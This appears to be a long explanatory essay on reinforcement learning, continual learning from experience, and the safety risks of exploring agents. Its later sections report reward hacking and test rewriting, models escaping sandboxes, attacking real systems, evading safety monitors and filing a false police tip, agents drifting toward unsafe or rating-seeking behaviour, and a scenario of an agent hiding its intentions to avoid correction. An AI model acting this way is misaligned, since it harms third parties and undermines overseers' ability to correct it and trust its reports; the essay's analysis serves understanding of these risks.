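RL can also narrow the range of solutions that a model acquired in pretraining. The model samples its most likely correct solutions most often, so those get the most reinforcement, and rarer ones become less likely even when they are equally good. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and found that ProRL raised average accuracy from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent but lowered the entropy of the final answers from 1.30 to 0.66, roughly equivalent to going from 3.7 equally likely answers to 1.9. Some of that drop is desirable, since a model that is always right gives only one answer. Individual tokens became slightly less predictable over the same training, so a model's wording can vary more while its final answers become more uniform.

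When Yue and colleagues made an RL model's output as random as the base model's, the RL model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

Training on demonstrations can expand the range of problems a model can solve more than RL does. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model on the same data set, either by imitation or by RL. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the RL model solved 40.8 per cent and the imitation-trained model 36.0. With 256 attempts, the imitation-trained model reached 66.9 per cent, the original model 63.2 and the RL model 55.1. Yue and colleagues had also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k well above the base model's. So although training a model on its own answers protects it from forgetting other tasks, as earlier experiments showed, answers from another source may be better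 for teaching it new methods.

Another approach is to reward the model for answers unlike those it has already given. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) turns each answer into a list of numbers $h$, taken from the model's internal activity, and adds a bonus for novelty. In its usual form, such a bonus depends on

$$h^\top\left(\lambda I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top\right)^{-1} h$$

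where the $h_i$ represent earlier answers and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda = 1$ and vectors of length one, an answer in an entirely new direction scores 1, and one that repeats nine earlier answers scores 0.1. AlphaGo Zero's search favours neglected moves in much the same way. The paper reports significant improvements, but an answer can be novel without being useful, so the method still needs a reliable check on correctness.

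### Theorems that no text contained

All these experiments used problems with known answers. In 2026, language models also solved problems that no one had solved before.

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$, and the exponent approaches 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. In May, a model from OpenAI (2026) disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

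On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also confirmed the proof, along with a more general theorem about related functions.

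These proofs show that a system trained on human text can go beyond existing human knowledge. No corpus contained either proof. Most mathematicians expected the opposite result on unit distances, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have been wrong. The proofs also can't be lucky guesses, as a three-digit AIME answer could be, because every step of a proof has to hold.

It is unclear how much RL contributed to the unit-distance and Riemann proofs. Pretraining probably supplied many of the ideas. The unit-distance proof relies on ideas that specialists in algebraic number theory already knew well, and the Riemann proof also uses published results. "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming," Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The unit-distance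 proof was new in applying those number theory ideas to plane geometry. RL may have taught the model to make such connections, or only to pursue them for long enough without losing track.

Search also matters, because a model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts will probably find it if someone runs it several thousand times and can recognise the correct proof. OpenAI measured how its models' success on the unit-distance problem varied with the computing power they used to answer it, but this does not show how the models acquired the ability.

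People also helped, to different degrees. OpenAI chose a collection of Erdős's problems to try, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) names one person who ran the model and two who verified the proof. Alpöge played a larger part, writing that he discovered the proof working with Claude, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

To isolate the effect of RL, researchers could give each model's pretrained version the same problem, number of attempts and checks. If the pretrained version also found a proof, RL would have made the discovery easier but would not have been necessary for it. Repeating the test without a mathematician's suggestions would show how much the human guidance contributed. Both tests would need model versions trained before the proofs were published, because later training data may include them.

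## Is learning from long streams of experience the next paradigm?

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so what it works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose agents that keep learning for as long as they run. They argue that the best human text is nearly used up, and that it can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has discovered. They expect the data that agents gather by acting to far exceed everything people have written.

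Silver uses a baby as his model for this kind of learning. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) describes a talk in which Silver played a sped-up video of a baby crawling around a room, picking up toys, handling them and putting them down. Sutton showed a similar video in Singapore that year, according to NUS News's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The comparison only partly fits Silver and Sutton's proposal. The baby learns all day from its own actions, as their agents would, but it also decides what to be interested in, whereas the agents in the essay mostly work towards goals that users give them.

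### Four changes

The first change Silver and Sutton propose is to give an agent a single continuous stream of experience instead of a series of short conversations. A health agent connected to someone's watch could track her sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on what had worked. It could also recommend something that has no benefit this week but helps by the summer.

The agent would also act outside the chat window. Language models already run code and operate computers through the same interfaces people use, and Silver and Sutton want them to monitor sensors, point telescopes and control laboratory robots too.

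Rewards would come from the consequences of an action. Silver and Sutton call such rewards grounded, and list exam results, energy use, profit and heart rate among the many signals that could supply them. Human opinion can also be grounded if it reports a consequence. Someone who has eaten a cake can report how it tasted, whereas an expert who only reads and approves the recipe is predicting how the cake will turn out.

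The fourth change concerns reasoning. A model that learns to think from human text may inherit human mistakes. A model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each of these explanations by running experiments. Silver and Sutton therefore want an agent to predict the results of its own actions, such as how a user's sleep will change if it recommends a gym, and to correct its model of the world when the predictions fail. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of thinking than human language.

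This last argument is stronger for physics than for mathematics. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture contradicted what most experts believed without any physical experiments, since reasoning is enough to check a proof. Physicists could not have found the speed of light by reasoning alone.

### A reward that the user can adjust

Any one of these signals makes a poor goal by itself. An agent that cared only about step counts might send its user out walking at midnight. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine many signals into one reward, according to what the user has asked for, and that the user's satisfaction could then adjust the combination. In symbols, the idea amounts to

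$$\max_{w}\; U(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_w(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $w$ sets how much each signal counts towards the reward $r_w$, $\pi_w$ is the policy that maximizes that reward, and $U$ is how satisfied the user is with the result. If the midnight walks ruin her sleep and she complains, $w$ changes so that sleep counts more and steps count less, and the agent learns a new policy for the new reward.

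This arrangement needs little human data. A watch that measures heart rate once a minute produces 10,080 readings a week, and the user might give one rating in that time. But 52 ratings a year are not many for working out which of several dozen signals she cares about, especially since her mood also depends on things the agent doesn't affect. Silver and Sutton only sketch the scheme and report no experiment with it.

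### A world too big to finish learning

An agent needs to keep learning only if there is always something left to learn. Amii (2023), a Canadian AI institute, summarises an argument that there is, made by Khurram Javed, then Sutton's doctoral student. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the two men, who founded a company called Oak Lab in 2026, extend the argument to simulators, which they also consider far simpler than the world. Any agent has to rely on approximations and keep updating them as its circumstances change.

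For example, suppose a sensor alternates between reading 0 for 1,000 steps and 10 for 1,000 steps, and a learner can hold only one number as its prediction. The best fixed number is 5, which gives a squared error of 25 at every step. A learner that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each new reading has an average squared error of about 0.53, because its predictions are far off only shortly after each switch.

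However, a fixed rule with a memory can do even better. If it always predicts that the next reading will repeat the last one, it is wrong only at the switch, and its average error is 0.1. The big world hypothesis is thus a good reason for an agent to keep taking in new information. Whether the agent must also change its parameters is a separate question, and it is the subject of much of the dispute about today's models.

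A larger model might also overcome the problem. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts Javed and Sutton's view with Huh and colleagues' platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models come to represent the same underlying reality as they grow. If Huh and colleagues are right, an agent trained in good enough simulations should cope with the real world straight away. If Javed and Sutton are right, it will always have to choose what to remember and what to forget. More computing power may not remove this limit, because it also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a formal setting in which the agent is part of the environment and so remains limited whatever its capacity.

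Silver and Sutton, who wrote the essay together, disagree about the big world hypothesis. Constantin (2026) reports in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose agents will learn inside simulated worlds. Sutton and Javed, however, call synthetic data "a big mistake". According to the essay, an earlier generation of agents mastered games in simulators but never moved on to open-ended problems in the real world. Ineffable's agents will have to do so, and their success would count against the stronger form of the hypothesis.

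### Watching and doing as partners

Dupoux and colleagues agree that models should go on learning after release, but want observation to remain half of the process. Their System A learns by predicting what it observes. Infants learn a good deal this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces from seeing the faces around them. System B learns by acting. Children learning to walk roll, crawl and fall over until something works, rather than copying adults from the start.

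Systems A and B make up for each other's weaknesses. System B's trial and error takes an enormous number of attempts when many actions are possible, as with a body that has hundreds of joints and muscles. System A can help by grouping movements into skills and predicting their results, so that the agent can plan instead of trying things blindly. Its prediction errors can also serve as a reward for curiosity. System B gives System A better data through actions such as turning the head or picking up an object. The controller, System M, monitors a few signals, such as confidence and prediction error, and switches between watching, acting, planning and replaying memories.

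Dupoux and colleagues propose fixing System M's rules at the agent's "birth" and using simulated evolution to find good ones. Each simulated lifetime would yield only one score. They expect the search to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion even if the lifetimes are short. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

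The camps disagree about what a learner should take from others. Silver and Sutton's essay leaves room for a pretrained start, and its main example, AlphaProof, had one. But Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, rules it out. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, promises "No pre-training. No imitation." Dupoux and colleagues want an agent to watch and copy its peers and listen to its teachers. They object to passive data because engineers choose it and because a model trained on it alone cannot tell what is worth learning next.

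The evidence so far favours keeping passive data, at least for general-purpose agents. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and language models get those from pretraining. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had exact rules and a well-matched opponent. A general agent would need simulated worlds that provided the equivalent for language, science and social life. Designing those worlds is a much harder problem, and people would still have to solve it.

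### What developers have built

It is hard to keep a network learning through a long series of tasks. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The network had lost plasticity, the ability to learn new things. This can happen when some units come to output zero for every input. Training no longer changes these units because they contribute nothing to the error, so less of the network can still learn.

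Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the least useful units to random values during training. The network trained this way showed no sign of losing its ability to learn. Sutton now describes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, as "totally curable" with the ideas behind this algorithm. The image experiment measured how well the network learned each new task, not how much it retained of earlier ones, so it does not establish his claim. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

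An agent that learns from each moment of a stream once, then discards it, also tends to become unstable, because consecutive moments resemble one another and a single odd one can disrupt the network. Agents usually store their experience and train on random batches of it instead, as the Atari agents did. Silver and Sutton cite *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024), which overcame this instability in simulated robots and Atari games. Its method limits the size of each update so that it cannot overshoot, and keeps a fading trace of recent activity so that a reward can also strengthen the actions that led up to it. It needed about as little experience as methods that store their data. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from a stream, but little evidence that it can retain years of varied knowledge.

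Some commercial products already learn from live use, though in batches. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the software company Cursor describes how it trains a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In the company's example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and nothing if the model stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

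$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best to speak up only when that chance is above 25 per cent. Cursor releases a version, collects people's responses to it for an hour or two, and uses them to train the next one. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them 28 per cent more often.

This reward is grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense, and the data are on-policy. But each interaction lasts a few seconds, and accepting an edit doesn't prove the code was good. The company's engineers also decide what to reward and when to release a new version, so Dupoux and colleagues would say that people are still doing System M's job.

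The two companies that Silver and Sutton founded have attracted more attention than these results. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest ever seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it had no product. *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026), a forecast by the prediction service FutureSearch, found no papers from the company as of 14 November. It also reports that Silver had predicted "strong evidence within a year" in an interview the month before. The money shows that investors trust Silver, whose record is exceptional, but they may consider the company a good bet even if they think the idea will probably fail.

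Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Oak Lab wants to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and thinks it needs new ideas rather than further adjustment. The best evidence for his approach is the plasticity research he and his colleagues did before the company existed.

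### Slow answers and rare rewards

Simulators can generate experience much faster than the real world. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a one-minute trial with a real robot, a single machine would have needed more than nine years. A thousand robots could finish in three and a half days, but measuring what a diet does over ten years takes ten years, however many patients take part.

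Mistakes cost money too. At a panel that Harris reported on, the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a person steers the proton beams at CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, by adjusting magnets in real time. A learning agent could in principle take over, but one bad guess would send the protons into a wall and melt the pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning suits problems where experiments are quick and almost free. Silver agreed that it suits cases where an agent can learn from small mistakes how to avoid big ones, which is not the case in much of medicine and engineering.

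Long streams also make rewards rare. Suppose an agent teaches someone Spanish and the reward is an exam in six months. If it makes one decision a minute, about 260,000 decisions come before the result, and the mark doesn't reveal which of them helped. Sutton's own answer, which he published in 1988, is temporal-difference learning. The agent learns to predict its total future reward from each state, $V(s)$, and after every step it calculates

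$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the student starts reading a Spanish newspaper and her predicted mark rises from 60 to 65, $\delta_t$ is about 5, and the agent can credit itself for recommending the newspaper without waiting for the exam. This works only once the predictions are good, and the agent has to learn to make them from exam results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that estimating such values from long, unfinished streams needs new methods.

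A pretrained model has a large advantage here. Its training data includes thousands of accounts of how people learn Spanish, so it can make a reasonable prediction on the first day. An agent with no pretraining would have to learn this from its own students.

### Would notes and retraining be enough?

A model with fixed parameters can still use its earlier experience if the record is in its context. GPT-5 worked out the blicket detector this way. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton allow that an agent may adapt "by any means", including within its context, so an agent with a long enough memory would satisfy their definition without changing its parameters.

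No model's context window is long enough yet to hold a lifetime of experience. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on sequences of up to a million tokens. That would hold every word a child hears in about 39 days, if she hears 7 million words a year. An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second would fill it in less than six hours. Developers therefore have agents write summaries of their work to a file and read them later. These notes work well for facts, such as which test always fails on Tuesdays, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. An agent that misjudges what will matter may also leave out something it later needs.

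Periodic retraining can fill some of these gaps. If a developer trains each new version on records of how the previous one did, the series learns from experience even though no single version does. Cursor retrains every couple of hours, which is fairly close to learning from a stream. The largest models are retrained less often, and a fact that concerns only one user or factory is unlikely to make it into the next version. Dupoux and colleagues consider such adaptations minor variations on a rigid system, compared with children, who learn a whole language while using it.

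A direct comparison would be more informative than either side's intuitions. Two copies of a model could do the same job for six months on the same computing budget, one updating its parameters from each day's work and the other keeping notes. If the first did much better, the case for continual learning would be strong. A small difference would suggest that most of what an agent learns on the job can be written down.

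### The forecast and the record since 2025

Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that AI systems would soon learn mainly from experience. They were right that reinforcement learning would grow in importance. Reasoning models trained on their own attempts have since become the norm, and for some products most of the computation now goes into the stages after pretraining.

But the systems that made the greatest progress differ considerably from the agents in the essay. The models that extended METR's time horizon to around 12 hours, and those that solved open problems in mathematics, were trained on enormous amounts of human text before they learned from experience. That later training consisted largely of separate tasks with a definite end, and the models reason at least partly in human language.

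Sutton has not updated his criticism of language models to reflect this progress. According to a Chinese news report by 金 (2026), *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he said at a conference in July 2026 that language models have no goals or rewards by which to judge their own behaviour, and that learning from human data cannot produce new knowledge. The first claim is true of pretraining but not of a model that has gone through reinforcement learning with a proof checker. The second is consistent with the proofs of 2026 only if it refers to pretraining alone.

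Continual learning could still matter a great deal without being a precondition for further progress, which is roughly the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's position. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that the learning abilities models lack make them less productive at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Sutton told his audience in Singapore that superintelligent agents would take several decades, and that most reinforcement learning algorithms still could not learn continually. Silver's prediction will be tested much sooner, because the year he allowed for strong evidence ends in October 2027.

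## What does autonomous exploration cost in safety?

An agent that learns from its own actions has to take some of them before it can predict their effects. Pretraining avoids this risk, since a wrong next-token prediction damages nothing. A model can be trained on accounts of a thousand chemical accidents without causing one, because other people ran the experiments and suffered the consequences. The model may still do harm when someone puts it to use.

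For an explorer, even small risks add up. Suppose one exploratory action in 100,000 does irreversible harm. The chance that a million such actions include at least one harmful one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.995\%$$

and on average there will be ten. A million actions is not many in machine learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million of its own answers, which were harmless because they went only to a program that checked them. The arithmetic becomes worrying when an agent's actions reach other people's computers, or machinery, or patients.

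### A limit on costs that nobody knows

Research on safe exploration looks for ways to try unfamiliar actions without causing unacceptable harm. A standard approach gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

If $c_t$ is 1 whenever a delivery robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, $d$ is the limit on the average number of collisions per run. Keeping cost and reward separate prevents the robot from making up for collisions by delivering more parcels, which it could do if it only lost points for each collision.

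The limit applies to an average, so even a strict one permits some disasters. With $d = 0.001$, we should expect up to ten collisions in 10,000 runs. Setting $d$ to zero would restrict the robot to actions it already knows to be safe, and a robot that starts with no knowledge doesn't know of any.

To stay within the limit, the agent also needs to know how much harm its actions cause. If it has to learn this by trial and error, it may break the limit while learning. Safe trials are weak evidence when the harm is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that an action does harm less than once in 100,000 times, the agent would need about 300,000 trials without an accident. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, that many trials would cause three accidents on average.

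A fixed corpus is a good source of prior knowledge, which can spare the agent many of these trials. A model can learn from text that mixing bleach with ammonia is dangerous, without trying it. Reading helps less with hazards specific to one building, and it can't make up for a penalty that the designers left out. A robot penalized for hitting people but not for blocking a fire exit can park in front of the exit and still meet its formal safety requirements.

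### Learning to cheat

Designers also make mistakes in the reward, which can lead to reward hacking, where a system earns reward without doing the task as intended. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes recalls a well-known case in which a program learning to race a boat in a video game got a high score by driving in circles and collecting points while the boat was on fire. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that the problem is more serious in large language models, partly because they can reason about how people evaluate them.

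Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour is rewarded, including cheating. Suppose a model never solves a certain programming task honestly, but one attempt in 1,000 rewrites the test so that it always passes. A group of 16 attempts then has about a 1.6 per cent chance of including the cheat. When it does, GRPO will reinforce the cheat strongly, as it does any rare success. A model that explores more widely will probably find the cheat sooner. Tasks with no honest solution are especially risky because only cheating is rewarded.

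Better exploration doesn't correct a wrong reward, and may make the agent better at maximising it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 set of small test environments, for language models. Reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures in these environments, and the paper suggests that better exploration alone may not correct them either.

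Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes safety problems in commercial training. In February 2026, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding many disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it overhauled them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty configuration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

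Cheating during training can spread to other behaviour. Anthropic took 80 of its real environments that it knew were vulnerable to cheating and deliberately trained a large model on them. In simulated tests, this model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. Before this training, the model did nothing so severe. The cheating model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, which would make the problem easy to miss.

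Anthropic had reported a similar effect in November 2025, when models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks also tried to sabotage safety research. Much of this wider misbehavior disappeared when the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, so the models may have been learning that they were the kind of system that breaks rules. The 2026 experiment used a training mix far worse than a normal one, so it shows how badly reward hacking can turn out but is weak evidence of how much harm it has done to any released model.

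### Agents that drift

An agent can also lose safe habits without anyone intending it. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several systems that improve through their own experience, including Absolute Zero, which writes and solves its own programming puzzles. Every model they tested responded less safely after self-training. They checked an Absolute Zero model every ten steps of a 200-step run and found that its safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

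The decline may seem surprising, since earlier experiments found that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers largely preserved its accuracy on other tasks. Refusing harmful requests may be less durable than those skills because training on programming puzzles doesn't reward it. But Shao and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with a copy trained on puzzles written by people, so the decline could come from further training of any kind, regardless of who chose the problems.

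Keeping notes, the simpler alternative to continual learning, has a similar safety problem, because drift doesn't require any change to a model's parameters. In another experiment, a coding agent based on a Qwen model with 480 billion parameters wrote down strategies from its own work over three rounds. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as reference material raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

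Some drift is sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and asked it ten safety questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, its performance on the safety questions had collapsed. Ten questions are too few to date the collapse precisely, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

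A larger test used memories that the researchers wrote. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models chose whatever had earned good ratings in the past over what the user needed. One medical agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. None of the models made such choices without the memories. The researchers designed the cases to encourage such choices, so we can infer little from the figure about how often this would happen in ordinary use.

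### Testing something that keeps changing

The refund agent would have passed a safety test at round 50. Developers usually test a model before release and rely on the results for as long as people use it, which makes sense only if the model changes little. But Cursor updates its editing model roughly every two hours. If a safety evaluation took a week, the results would be about 84 versions out of date. Developers could run a quicker automatic test on every version, but it would catch only the failures they had thought to test for.

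Even a model that has stopped learning may behave differently after testing, because it may have acquired a goal that matches the intended one in familiar situations but not in others. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes compares it to people whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though taking it would be highly rewarding to the brain. Someone who had designed the brain's reward would consider their refusal a failure.

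An explorer is more exposed to this problem than a passive model because it seeks out unfamiliar situations. It can also learn from each of them, which may correct a faulty goal over time, but this helps only if the first encounter does no lasting damage.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident.

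In each case, the model had to find a secret piece of text on a fictional target's computer. It was told it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this mismatch to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Throughout, it described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

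Anthropic at first took this reasoning at face value, but then restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This comparison is the best support for Anthropic's conclusion that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, because it shows the model could interpret the signs correctly outside the task.

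An incident that Anthropic disclosed in October was closer to exploration. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), the company had asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in a police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

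Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. This is the problem of unknown costs again, since somebody listed the harmful actions in advance and missed one. A spam filter or a clerk marked the tip as spam, which limited the damage. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

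None of these agents was exploring in order to learn. Haiku chose its own tasks, but only because it was instructed to. In the cybersecurity incidents, the models kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals or of attempts to hide their actions. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that curiosity makes agents dangerous. A curious agent with no secret text to find might have lost interest and done less harm, because much of the trouble came from persistence. But a reward for novelty would also give an agent a reason to probe any system that responded unexpectedly, and there are many such systems on the internet.

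The incidents are more informative about containment. An agent cannot reliably judge whether it is somewhere safe to experiment, especially when it needs a particular answer to continue its task. Rare failures also become likely when developers run enough tests. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 runs, a rate of about one in 23,500. Someone who tried the same exercises a few hundred times would probably have seen nothing wrong. The rate may have been much higher among runs with a working internet connection.

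Reinforcement learning's role remains unclear. Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments contributed to the incidents. However, biased reasoning did not become more common during the training runs Anthropic examined, and adding environments designed to teach good behaviour made it less common.

### The nursery and the sandbox

A child also acts before she knows what will happen, usually without serious harm, partly because she is weak and slow and can be in only one place at a time. Adults, who understand the dangers better than she does, put the bleach on a high shelf, and one of them is usually nearby when she finds something they forgot to move. When she does something alarming, they often notice within seconds. By contrast, one of the Claude incidents happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

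Developers try to provide similar protection with sandboxes. Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked its testing partners to cut off the internet by default, check the settings before every evaluation and monitor the model as it works. Before they start, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also make sure every exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the exercise.

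Anthropic also recommends stating limits as instructions instead of facts. For example, a prompt should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "There is no internet." A child who is told only that the stove is off has no reason to keep away if it turns out to be on, whereas "Don't touch the stove" applies either way.

Still, a sandbox is harder to secure than a nursery, because it may have to contain a system that is better at breaking into computers than its designers are at securing them, and thousands of copies may test its defences at once. Supervision is harder too. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated.

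A simulator avoids direct harm, but it teaches an agent only about the dangers its designers included. It is also an imperfect test of what an agent would do in reality. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their lower rate is encouraging, but we can't tell what they would have done if they had believed the harm was real.

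### Can people correct an agent in time?

Silver and Sutton concede that learning from experience increases some risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and agents that stop reasoning in human terms may be harder to understand. But Silver and Sutton also see advantages. A fixed system can become unsuited to a changing world without detecting the change. A learning agent could notice that its behaviour was causing distress and adjust.

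Silver and Sutton also argue that a harmful reward could be corrected in time. If an agent with the goal of making paperclips began to use up the world's resources, people would show concern, and the reward could be changed before the damage became extreme. Physical experience also takes time, since even an AI-designed drug has to go through trials, and they think this may slow AI's self-improvement.

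Waiting for feedback would slow learning more in medicine than in software, where a proof checker or a simulator can respond almost immediately. AI research consists largely of writing and running code, so self-improvement may be one of the areas slowed least. But slow feedback doesn't make any single action less harmful. If a drug's side effects take ten years to appear, many people may have taken it by then.

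Byrnes disputes the claim about correcting the reward, arguing that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit every signal that Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward might combine. A fitness agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or drug the user to make her sleep longer. If all the possible combinations reward something dangerous, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help. He calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". The user's satisfaction isn't a safe target either, because an agent could raise it by pressuring her.

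Byrnes also explains why the current way of correcting agents might later fail. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, and if necessary switch it off and change the reward. An agent good enough at planning would expect this and prepare for it, perhaps by behaving well until it could no longer be stopped. If it then copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward, developers would be too late to correct it.

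This is a convincing criticism of the scheme. Silver and Sutton give no formula for the reward that would withstand these objections, and they acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. It is less certain as a forecast, because it concerns agents that plan much better than present ones and get almost all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that open-ended autonomous learning will bring severe problems beyond those with the reward.

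He is less worried about language models because he thinks they get most of their behaviour from imitating people, most of whom care about others. If he is right, training on a fixed corpus has a safety benefit that an agent trained only on its own experience would lack. Ineffable Intelligence has ruled out both pretraining and imitation, so it would need another source of decent behaviour.

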